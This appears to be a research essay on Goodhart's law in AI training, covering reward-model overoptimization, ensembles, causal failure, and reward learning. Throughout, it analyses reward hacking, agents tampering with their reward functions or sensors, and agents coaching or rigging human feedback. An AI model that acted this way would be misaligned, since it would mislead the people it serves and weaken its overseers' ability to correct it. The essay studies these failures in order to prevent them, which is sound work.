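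A common safeguard in training language models is to keep the model near its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The training objective often includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model's distribution of answers has moved from the original.

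Kwa and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fail, without assuming that the error and the true utility are independent. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. Suppose, for example, that the model gives an answer with a reward of 1,000 one time in a million. Training it to give that answer one time in a hundred raises the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, a unit of KL divergence. If the rewards were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. If the high reward was an error, the trained model is no more useful than the original. If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the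 true utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 answers from a chat model were approximately normally distributed. One reward model's results on 30,000 strings of random tokens were ambiguous, but they judged the distribution more likely to be light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best string 1 percent of the time would have diverged from the original model by more than 13 nats and gained only a few hundredths of a point of reward. They hadn't searched the whole space of strings, so they couldn't rule out rarer and larger errors.

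### What happens to real reward models

The light tails are puzzling, because optimizing against a reward model does eventually make answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of them.

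They applied optimization pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n sampling followed

d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the logarithm of d replaces the last d. The researchers proposed the first formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it also fitted when they went up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance.

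Gao and colleagues interpreted their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart failure. They attributed the gap between the proxy's slope and α to regressional failure. They argued that extremal failure was mostly responsible for β, because if the gold score were normally distributed and the proxy's error were independent of it and either normal or very small, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. They suggested that extremal failure could arise if a proxy learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, then kept rewarding length where it no longer helps.

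A rise and fall doesn't identify the cause, though, because the hotel table shows the same curve with errors that are independent of true value and occasionally huge. Kwa and colleagues considered this explanation for the results of Gao and colleagues, since the two groups tested different reward models. But they thought it more likely that the error depends on the true utility, because pushing for a high error may activate features of the proxy that people dislike. Dependence would be the more worrying explanation, since, unlike independent error, it allows a search to end up worse than where it began.

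### Averaging several reward models

Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to make Goodhart's law less severe, and researchers had already tried this with reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxies on the same data and compared three ways to combine their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimization), and subtracting a multiple of the variance between the scores from the mean to penalize disagreement.

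Here is how the three rules would score some made-up answers, subtracting half the variance in the third.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Very long | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks the odd answer above the plain one because a single model scores it very highly, and the two cautious rules reverse this ranking. If all five models have wrongly learned that longer is better, all three rules choose the very long answer.

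The setup followed Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with a quarter of the comparisons mislabeled, to imitate disagreement between human raters. With correct labels, all three rules improved the final gold score for best-of-n sampling by up to about 30 percent over a single proxy. With the mislabeled data, the gain was up to about 75 percent, but the mean eventually overoptimized, while the cautious rules did not, even with 12,500 answers to choose from.

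In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered its performance. With correct labels, the variance between the five proxies nearly tripled during training on their mean, so the language model was moving toward answers on which the proxies disagreed. With mislabeled data and a penalty on disagreement, the variance rose by only about 20 percent.

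This would be evidence for caution and against averaging if the five proxies were a fair sample of the agent's beliefs about what people want, but they were too alike for that. They had the same architecture, pretrained starting point and data, and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the data. A true posterior would give weight to every reward function in proportion to its prior probability and how well it explains the comparisons, including functions that match all the comparisons but rate very long answers badly. Five training runs of the same network will include such a function only if one of them happens to produce it.

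The spread between the five models therefore measures how much the result depends on chance in training, and it can be small even where there is no evidence. Subtracting the spread or taking the minimum across the models corrects some of this overconfidence. That agrees with Armstrong's view that a good reason for caution belongs in the hypotheses, but it also shows that caution can be a useful patch when nobody has written down the right hypotheses. Ensembles still have some value as a measure of uncertainty. Coste and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles often did better than more complex Bayesian methods for neural networks.

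*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that the errors that matter for extremal failure are the ones all ensemble members share. It compared ensembles of reward models pretrained with different random seeds against ensembles whose members differed only in the fine-tuning seed. The first kind, whose members should differ more, generalized better. Both kinds beat a single model, but neither eliminated reward hacking, because in some cases all the members made similar errors. Optimizing for one reward model also did not raise the score from another trained on the same data, so the data leave a good deal undetermined.

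Later work has mostly reduced the compute that ensembles need or made their members more varied. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one model that has three output heads, and got a similar gold score. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes methods that average the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions, and methods that combine specialized models, which are usually slower to run. Variety helps only to the extent that the members make different errors, so a hundred reward models trained without any ten-thousand-word answers may still all rate one highly.

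### Knowing only that the proxy fails

An agent that knows its proxy fails at the extreme might hope to do without detailed hypotheses about the tails. In *All I know is Goodhart*, a single inequality, that maximizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing, kept symmetric errors from canceling out. Armstrong explains why he expects the inequality to hold using a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. Nobody's true goal is to make as few nails as possible from a given amount of metal, so errors in the two directions aren't equally plausible.

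The commenter's objection concerns how much the agent can learn about other plans from one inequality. That depends on whether the agent's hypotheses link the plans' errors. In the earlier example, the modest plan is worth 6, the first all-out plan has an error of −20, and the second scores 9.9 on the proxy with an error of 20 or −20. If the second plan's error matches the first one's with probability q, its expected value is 9.9 − 20 × (2q − 1), so the agent prefers the modest plan once q exceeds about 0.6. If the errors are unrelated, q is one half and the agent repeats its mistake by choosing the second all-out plan.

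The inequality also doesn't show where to stop. Another commenter gave an example with a true utility of x + 2y, a proxy of x, and a limit of 20 on x + y. Starting from x = 2 and y = 10, raising x to 10 lifts the true utility from 22 to 30. Raising x further takes resources from y, and at x = 20 the true utility falls to 20. An agent that knew the form of the utility and of the limit, but not the numbers, would still not know when to stop.

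### Evidence from the region the optimizer will reach

A little data from beyond the usual range can settle which tail hypothesis is right, though more data from within that range can't. Suppose Anna's father tries a trek of eleven days. With k = 5, the steady hypothesis predicts 11 points and the bend hypothesis predicts 5. If the error in his report has a standard deviation of 1, the report will typically shift the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of more than sixty million. Anna can then choose thirty days if he is still enjoying himself and ten if he isn't, for an expected score of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28, compared with 18 without the test. The test helps even more with k = 12, when she would otherwise have stayed at ten days.

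An eleven-day trek can reveal a bend at ten days, though, but not one at twenty, so Anna would have to lengthen the treks step by step and check after each one. Developers do something similar when they collect new human comparisons on the partly trained model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that if training covers the same total distance d in r rounds, with fresh feedback for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log r. If α and β stay the same from round to round, as the estimate assumes, new feedback reduces the extremal part of the failure and leaves the regressional part, the one in α, unchanged. The estimate has to break down when the rounds become too short.

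The amount of evidence needed can be very large. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on how much any policy can gain from M comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. Whatever the training method, the gain over the original model is at most

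σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the limit on the KL divergence. If every answer is relevant and K is not the constraint, a gain of four standard deviations requires at least about 1,500 comparisons, five requires 134,000, and six requires about 33 million.

The ceiling exists because an answer that appears in no comparison has a posterior mean equal to the prior mean. In this model, an agent that averages correctly is never misled about unfamiliar answers, but it can't benefit from them. Real reward models extrapolate from similar answers, which can lead to larger gains but is also how they fail. Aouad and colleagues' law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation when they tested it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), because a looser limit risks overoptimization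 and a tighter one gives up gains that the data could support.

Others doubt that testing can make hard optimization safe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't locate in advance the point where optimization turns harmful, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. The trek supports the premise, since no number of short treks locates the bend. The conclusion also requires that an agent past that point would resist correction, making the harm irreversible. If Anna's father can come home on day eleven, she can find the bend by crossing it and losing k points. If he can't, she has to rely on the weight she gave the bend hypothesis before he left.

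Researchers could test an ensemble in the tails by sampling answers from the language model at increasing distances from its starting point, having people or a gold model score them, and comparing the ensemble's error with the spread between its members. If the error grows faster than the spread, the members agree in a region where they are all wrong, and their average gives far too little weight to the hypotheses that would have stopped the search.

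## Causal failure and whether the hypotheses predict the effects of intervention

Extremal failure occurs when a search leaves the familiar range, but causal failure can occur well inside it. Causal failure happens because the agent sets a variable that it has previously only observed. Averaging can prevent this only if the agent's hypotheses predict the effects of setting that variable, not just which things tend to occur together.

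### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

Anna has noticed that men who own more hiking gear enjoy mountain holidays more. Let M be how much gear a man owns and G how much he enjoys the mountains, each measured from its average. Under the shared-cause hypothesis, a man's keenness on walking, X, causes both. X has variance 1, and M and G each equal X plus their own random noise of variance 1. Under the direct hypothesis, the gear itself increases enjoyment, and each unit of M adds half a point to G.

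Under both hypotheses, men who own m units of gear enjoy the mountains m/2 more than average. On the shared-cause hypothesis, this is because half the variation in gear comes from keenness, so men with m units are on average m/2 keener and enjoy themselves that much more. If, on the direct hypothesis, M has variance 2 and the noise in G has variance 1.5, then every combination of gear and enjoyment has the same probability under both hypotheses.

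The predictions differ once Anna buys her father m units of gear, which is the intervention do(M=m). The gift doesn't make him any keener, so on the shared-cause hypothesis it adds no enjoyment. Suppose each unit also reduces enjoyment by 0.3 points, because Anna has less money left for the hotel.

| | Shared-cause hypothesis | Direct hypothesis | Average at equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected enjoyment of a man who already owns m units | m/2 | m/2 | m/2 |
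| Expected enjoyment after do(M=m) | 0 | m/2 | m/4 |
| Net gain per unit bought | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

An agent that treats the correlation as causal expects to gain 0.2 per unit, so it buys as much as it can. With a limit of 10 units, it expects to gain 2, but it loses 3 if the shared-cause hypothesis is true. The averaging agent buys nothing, and would buy only if the direct hypothesis had a probability above 0.6.

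If gear is free, the averaging agent buys up to the limit as long as the direct hypothesis has any probability. This does no harm, since the gear is at worst useless under either hypothesis. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that heavy gear tires him out and every unit takes away a full point. If the direct hypothesis has a probability of 0.5, each unit still adds 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 points on average, so the agent buys all ten and accepts a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 points.

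More data of the same kind will never help Anna decide, because both hypotheses predict it equally well. Reports of short treks couldn't reveal the bend for the same reason. Measuring keenness as well would help, because on the shared-cause hypothesis gear and enjoyment are unrelated among equally keen men.

Anna can also distinguish the hypotheses by experiment. If she gives one man 10 units, the shared-cause hypothesis predicts an enjoyment of 0 and the direct hypothesis predicts 5. A result that matches either prediction shifts the odds by a factor of about 600 or more. The test loses her 3 points, so it isn't worthwhile for a single gift. But if she is choosing gifts for a hundred men, testing on one of them first gives her an expected total of about 91 points, compared with 0 if she never buys. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) includes this benefit of testing in its model of an agent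 that is unsure which causal model is true. The agent values an action for its immediate utility and also, at a discount, for how much better it can choose after seeing the result.

Observational data can also hide a cause. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 conference talk, gives the example of the Watt governor, a device that adjusts an engine's steam supply to hold its speed steady. When the governor works well, the steam supply changes with the load while the speed barely moves. Data on steam supply and speed alone would therefore show almost no correlation, although the steam drives the engine.

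### Selecting high values and setting them

Causal failure does not occur if Anna only chooses among men and does not change how much gear they own. Under either hypothesis, the man with the most gear out of a thousand owns about 4.6 units more than average and enjoys the mountains about 2.3 points more. If she instead gives 4.6 units to a man of average keenness, his enjoyment rises by 2.3 points under the direct hypothesis and does not change under the shared-cause hypothesis. Choosing a man does not disturb the link between his gear and whatever made him buy it, whereas a gift adds gear without changing that cause.

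The choice is safe only if the men come from the same population as her data. In a club whose members are all equally keen, gear doesn't predict enjoyment under the shared-cause hypothesis, so choosing the best-equipped member doesn't help her. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as a non-causal failure that resembles the extremal type, because fixing X has changed the regime. They treat other causal mistakes similarly. If someone overlooks an intermediate step between goal and metric and then selects without intervening, the step adds noise and makes regressional failure worse.

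*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, by Manheim, draws the same distinction. A commenter on it asked which cases were left to count as causal failure, and the answer is those where somebody intervenes. The label matters less for the averaging agent, because all these mistakes enter the score through wrong probabilities for outcomes.

### What a hypothesis must contain

Each of the three forms of causal failure requires the agent to know something different about the causal structure.

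When the agent acts on a shared cause, its hypotheses must include that cause and its effects on both metric and goal. Suppose a course brings every member of a club to the same high level of keenness. Everybody enjoys the mountains more, but gear no longer correlates with enjoyment. If Anna then picks the best-equipped of a thousand members, the old correlation leads her to expect about 1.6 points more enjoyment than from an average member, but she gets nothing extra. To predict this, her hypotheses must include the fact that gear stops being informative about enjoyment after the course.

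When the agent acts on an intermediary, its hypotheses must get the direction of causation right and distinguish different ways of setting the same variable. In the homework example, a hypothesis that contains only "amount of homework" doesn't distinguish a pupil who does more homework from one who is given it already finished.

In metric manipulation, the hypotheses must include the agent's own action as a cause of the metric's reading. Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a simulated dog that wants a walk. High pressure usually brings sunshine, and a barometer shows the pressure correctly nine times in ten. The dog gets 8 points for a sunny walk without a coat and 4 for a rainy walk with one, and loses 8 if its choice doesn't suit the weather. It can wait a turn for 1 point, or use the turn to press a button that sets the barometer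 to "high" but doesn't affect the weather.

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on the problem ten times each. In the version where the pressure was hidden and changed at random from turn to turn, A2C always learned to wait for a high reading and averaged 4.15 points. DQN always learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and it averaged 2.05 points.

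These figures agree with a direct calculation. After a natural high reading, the chance of sun is 0.82 and a walk without a coat averages 5.12. After the dog presses the button, the chance of sun is 0.5 and the walk averages 0. Half the time the dog sees a high reading at once, and half the time it loses 1 by pressing the button and gains nothing, so it averages about 2.06.

DQN learns from a memory of past experience that does not record whether the dog had just pressed the button. Ashton suggests that this mixes informative readings with uninformative ones, and that adding past actions to the memory might solve the problem. Ashton offers only a tentative explanation for why A2C succeeded.

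Neither algorithm averages over hypotheses. An agent that did would value pressing at 5.12 × p − 1, where p is the probability it gives to the hypothesis that a forced reading means the same as a natural one. Waiting is worth about 3.1, so this agent would press only if p were above about 0.8, whereas an agent that cannot represent the press in effect sets p to 1.

### Causal failure without uncertainty

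Manheim and Garrabrant write that causal failure "does not require any uncertainty" or any misunderstanding of the relationships involved. Their example is a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills. Many windmills in one area slow the wind there, which invalidates the model. This seems to threaten the whole case for averaging, since better probabilities can't prevent a failure that occurs even without uncertainty.

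Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, but such a collapse need not harm anyone. For example, a regulator who knows exactly how windmills slow the wind can allow for it, build the right number and get the expected power. The old relationship breaks down, but the regulator is neither disappointed nor worse off. The regulator loses only by continuing to rely on the old relationship, which it must do in Manheim and Garrabrant's model because it can act only on the proxy. An averaging agent isn't bound in this way, because it scores outcomes using its hypotheses about the true utility. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow that the failure can come from mistaken causal beliefs or lack of foresight.

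Certainty doesn't restore the information a metric carried before somebody set it. Under the shared-cause hypothesis, seeing how much gear a man bought for himself reduces the variance of Anna's estimate of his enjoyment from 2 to 1.5, but seeing gear she gave him doesn't reduce it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives cases in which an agent can reach the best expected reward by setting only one of two variables, but never by setting both. The causal diagram by itself doesn't always show which variables to leave alone, because the answer can depend on how strong the effects are. So the actions the agent compares must include leaving the metric as it is.

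### Mixing several metrics

Manheim argued in a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that averaging helps specifically with causal failure, when no other party is involved. Causal failure happens when the chosen metric correlates with the goal but does not cause it. If much of the mixture is causally connected to the goal in a way the agent can't game, the agent has a reason to pursue the goal itself.

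His example is an AI whose designers mistake endorphins, the brain's own painkillers, for the whole of human good. It might fill the universe with rats on drugs that make them happy. If the designers put half the weight on life satisfaction, rats are no longer necessarily the best option, because satisfied people have plenty of endorphins too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that rats score 10 for endorphins and 0 for satisfaction per unit of resources, averaging 5, while people score 6 and 8, averaging 7. But if people need twice the resources, they score only 3 and 4 per unit, averaging 3.5, and the AI would choose rats again. Manheim conceded that no weighting can fix a bad enough goal.

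Demski replied with his paperclip and staple example, in which averaging doesn't necessarily lead the agent to serve both goals. Manheim answered that causal uncertainty is different, because acting on the true cause tends to raise every metric that depends on it, while raising one metric doesn't raise the others.

A school example shows when each is right. Suppose a school is unsure which of k measures captures what its pupils should learn, and gives each measure equal weight. Better teaching uses 6 units of resources and raises all k measures by one point. Faking a one-point gain on any single measure uses 1 unit and raises the average by 1/k.

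| Number of measures | Gain in the average per unit spent on teaching | Gain per unit spent on faking one measure | What the agent does first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1 | Fakes |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Fakes |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.10 | Teaches |

The agent teaches when teaching takes less than k times the effort of faking one measure. Manheim is right when the metrics are all effects of one cause and the agent has to fake each of them separately. This protection against faking disappears if one trick fakes them all, as it might if the school keeps all its results in one database. It also disappears when the pupils can't learn any more, because the agent then puts the rest of its effort into faking. Demski is right when the metrics stand for rival goals, such as paperclips and staples, because no low-effort action raises both.

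### Reward models and the features people approve of

Uncertainty about causes can also be uncertainty about values. People may prefer long answers because they like length, or because long answers tend to contain more of what they wanted. A reward model learns only which features are associated with approval, but a language model trained on its scores changes those features. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a reward model that has learned an observational probability when the developer needed the effect of the intervention do(D), where D is the answer.

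In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give conditions under which comparison data do reveal effects. Judges who see different answers must not differ systematically from one another, and every combination of relevant features must have some chance of appearing. They point out that users who write their own prompts violate the first condition. For example, medical experts ask technical questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do.

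Suppose a fifth of users are experts, but experts are four fifths of those who see jargon. If jargon is worth 1 point to an expert and −1 to anybody else, the ratings show an average gain of 0.6, but giving jargon to everybody produces an average loss of 0.6. A hypothesis that doesn't account for who is asking can't predict this reversal.

The second condition fails when two features always occur together, for example if answers on work topics always have a formal tone. The data then can't separate the effects of topic and tone, so the posterior relies on the prior, as Anna's does. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions, in which developers deliberately vary features of the answers.

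Other researchers have tried to build the causal assumptions into the reward model. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates features that cause the true reward from features that don't, such as length, and requires the score to stay the same when only the non-causal features change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains on pairs of answers that differ in quality and on pairs labeled as ties because their differences are irrelevant. Adding the ties made the model more robust than training on the quality pairs alone.

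The second of these papers also identifies a difficulty with experiments on text. Changing an irrelevant feature can change a relevant one, and the reverse. For example, lengthening an answer to test the effect of length may add useful content. The paper therefore includes a kind of tie that needs no such edits. Both methods still depend on a correct judgment about which features don't matter. Wrongly judging that formality never matters to anyone, for instance, gives zero probability to a hypothesis that might be true.

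*On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found that a model that learns from data without accounting for their causal structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal.

### Causal diagrams of reward tampering

An agent may also be able to change the process that scores it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyzes this with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the scores it maximizes and circles for everything else, and arrows show which variables can affect others. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows runs from one of its decisions through that variable to a score, so a diagram can rule out a reason to tamper but can't prove that one exists.

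In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the initial reward function wrongly favors rocks. The agent can correct it by visiting the user, or step on special tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between +1 and −1. Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each type would do.

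| How the agent scores outcomes | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whichever reward function is in force at the time | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, allowing for how later changes would alter its own behavior | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present reward function, planning as if later changes would not alter its behavior | Does not avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
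| By its estimate of what the user really wants | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
| By the reward function the user would have chosen had the agent followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts that this rewards diamonds, and collects them |

Estimating what the user really wants amounts to maximizing posterior mean utility. In the diagram, the user's wishes affect the agent's score, but no arrow leads from the agent's actions to those wishes. The score doesn't depend on the metric, so the agent gains nothing by switching the tiles to manipulate the metric.

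The same reasoning covers an agent that tampers with its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If its reward depends on what the camera shows, it covers the lens with diamonds. If the reward depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, the pictures don't help, because the agent knows it put them there. This is like the example of the dog's barometer when the model includes the button press. The solution works only if the agent's beliefs track the real diamonds and the reward function reads those beliefs correctly.

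Everitt and colleagues prove less for the estimating agent than for the agent that plans as if changes to its reward function would not affect it. Under their assumptions, the estimating agent's only reason to influence the user's data is to make them more informative, but it could still do this by forcefully interrogating the user. These assumptions include that the data affect the world only through the agent and carry information only about the user's wishes. The designer also has to supply an evidence model, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn the model from data. A wrong model makes manipulation possible. The analysis covers only tampering, and an agent with no reason to tamper can still hold wrong hypotheses about what people want.

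### What depends on the choice of decision theory

Demski left causal failure out of his essay because it "opens up the whole decision-theoretic can of worms". Decision theories differ on which probabilities go into the score. Causal decision theory uses P(s | do(a)), the probability of an outcome if the agent brings a about. Evidential decision theory uses P(s | a), its probability given that the agent chose a. If Anna's father is choosing gear for himself, evidential decision theory may let him count the purchase as a sign that he is keen. On the shared-cause hypothesis, he then expects m/2 points from m units, and if he really buys because he is keen, he gets them on average. His forecast is correct, but he still wastes his money because he would have been just as keen without the gear. If he buys only because he worked out the correlation, his purchase is little evidence of his keenness.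 An evidential reasoner who takes this into account stops expecting the gain, and the two theories agree. They still disagree when the agent's choice stays correlated with something it doesn't cause, as when another agent runs the same program or has predicted the choice. Neither averaging over value hypotheses nor being right on average settles which probabilities to use in those cases.

### Testing predictions under intervention

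For a single metric, an evaluator can determine whether the agent predicts the effects of intervention by setting the metric at random in some cases and comparing the agent's forecast with the result. Testing forecasts only on new observational data can't determine this, because Anna's two hypotheses would both pass with the same score.

Comparing an ensemble's error with the spread between its members, as in the tails, would also show whether the ensemble expresses causal uncertainty. It might not, because five models trained on the same comparisons could all learn that gear is worth half a point per unit, whereas a posterior with equal weight on the two hypotheses has one slope of 0 and one of 0.5. To run this test, the evaluator would edit answers so that a single feature changes and ask people to judge the edited versions. The results would be less clean because it is difficult to change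 only one feature at a time.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains a theorem by Richens and Everitt that connects good performance under intervention with causal knowledge. Suppose an agent faces many local changes to its environment, such as fixing one variable or hiding one observation. If its choices are always nearly optimal, they determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility, and if they are always exactly optimal, the model is exact. The result holds for almost all environments that meet certain regularity conditions. In these environments, an agent whose choices don't reflect the right causal structure must therefore do badly under some such change, whatever it averages over. The theorem assumes the agent's utility function is known, so it doesn't cover an agent that is also learning what people want.

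Manheim's claim about mixed metrics also needs a test. He wasn't sure how to do this, but he suggested generating causal graphs in which an agent controls a random subset of the variables and maximizes metrics correlated with an unobserved goal. An experimenter could vary the number of metrics and how many of them a single action can fake. If the school example is a good guide, adding metrics should help while the agent has to fake each one separately, and should stop helping once a single action can fake them all.

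## Adversarial failure when the evidence about values is manipulated

An agent that correctly predicts the effects of its actions can still suffer adversarial failure if somebody, perhaps the agent itself, has falsified its evidence about what people want. The agent uses its evidence model, P(D | u), to turn evidence into probabilities for the candidate utility functions, then uses those probabilities as weights when it averages. If the evidence model treats a forged report as sincere, the weights will be wrong, and averaging can't correct them.

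### False reports among a hundred

Suppose a hundred friends of Anna's father each report how much he would enjoy the mountains, on a scale where 0 is a typical man's enjoyment. Anna has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and her evidence model assumes that each report is the truth plus independent normal noise of variance 1. The prior then counts as much as one report, so

posterior mean = (sum of the reports)/101.

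The posterior standard deviation is 1/√101, or about 0.1.

If somebody raises a single report by 1,010, the posterior mean rises by 10. The stated standard deviation stays near 0.1, because it depends only on the number of reports. Anna is therefore as confident as before, even though her estimate is now off by about a hundred standard deviations.

A heavy-tailed evidence model handles this easily. If Anna expects one source in a hundred to be broken, as in the hotel example, she will almost certainly attribute the absurd report to a broken source, and her estimate will hardly move.

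Many coordinated reports can still defeat this model. Suppose the true value is 0 and someone forges 53 of the hundred reports to read 10. The model then treats the 47 honest reports as broken, and the posterior mean jumps to about 9.8. With 50 forgeries, Anna would still be right, because her prior favors values near 0. A subtler forger could place 20 reports 2 above the truth. None of them looks broken, and together they move the estimate by about 0.4, which is four times the standard deviation the model reports.

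The model fails here because it assumes that broken sources err independently. If Anna suspected that one person had written all 53 matching reports, she could count them as a single report, but her evidence model would already have to include that possibility.

### Coaching the answer

The agent itself may also spoil the evidence. Suppose a booking program assigns probability 1/2 to Anna's father wanting a mountain trek and 1/2 to his wanting a quiet week by a lake. The trek is worth 10 if he wants it, the lake is worth 2 if he wants that, and either is worth nothing if he wants the other. If the program asks him honestly and he answers truthfully, the expected value is 6. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is the trek, with an expected value of 5.

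The program could also coach him with leading questions until he says "trek" whatever he wants. If its evidence model ignores the coaching, it becomes certain that he wants the trek and forecasts 10, though the trek is still worth only 5 on average. If the model includes the coaching, the answer has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so their probabilities stay at one half. Coaching is then worth 5, and the program asks him without leading questions instead.

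The program can forecast 10 in advance only if it predicts that coaching will produce the answer "trek" whatever the father wants, then contradicts that prediction by interpreting the answer as if he would give it only when he wanted the trek. A program with a single wrong evidence model, which treats coaching as another way of asking, makes a milder mistake.

| Evidence model | Forecast if it asks honestly | Forecast if it coaches | What it does | True average |
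|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that coaching fixes the answer | 6 | 5 | Asks honestly | 6 |
| Treats coaching as an honest question | 6 | 6 | Coaches only if that is easier | 5 if it coaches |
| Predicts the coached answer, then takes it at face value | 6 | 10 | Coaches | 5 |

Maxwell, whose question-asking agent came up earlier, proposed in the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that an agent should ask only the question with the highest subjective value of information. That rule doesn't exclude coaching, because a program that takes coached answers at face value would calculate that coaching raises the forecast from 5 to 10, while the honest question raises it only to 6.

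### Why the expected posterior equals the prior

An agent that uses the same evidence model to predict and to interpret can't expect any action to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. Let a be a way of asking and d an answer. Averaged over the possible answers, the posterior probability of a value hypothesis u is

Σ P(d | a) × P(u | d, a) = Σ P(u, d | a) = P(u | a) = P(u).

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second sums the joint probabilities of u and each answer. The last step holds if the choice of question neither changes what the father wants nor depends on it. So the expected posterior equals the prior.

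After an honest question, the probability of the trek hypothesis is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so it averages one half. After coaching, it stays at one half if the program interprets the answer correctly. If the program takes the answer at face value, the probability always goes to 1, which breaks the rule.

The agent can still gain from asking, because better evidence lets it choose better afterwards. Everitt and colleagues found no other reason for their estimating agent to influence the user's data.

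### Reward learning that the agent can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while also maximizing it. It defines a learning process as any rule that gives probabilities to reward functions based on a complete history of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if it only uncovers facts that the environment had already fixed. It is unriggable if the agent's behavior can't change the expected result of learning, which is the average of the reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Bayesian learning about a fixed fact has both properties if the evidence model is right.

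In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. A career in banking is worth 10 if banking is the goal, and a career in medicine is worth 1 if medicine is the goal.

| What the child believes about the parents | Type of learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either career is equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
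| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | It can change the answer, but not the average result |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | It settles the career |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1, because it then gets 9 instead of the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet the penalty makes asking her worse than asking the father, whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabeling of its reward functions would make the best policy give up reward in this way, with certainty and by the standard of every reward function the agent might learn.

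An unriggable process never leads to that sacrifice, but it can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own color wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards but not the colors, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The rewards for a white win and a black win each keep a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap them because it is easier to lose on purpose than to win. The equivalent for Anna's father would be a trick that made him say the opposite of what he meant. The average belief would not change, but every answer taken at face value would be wrong.

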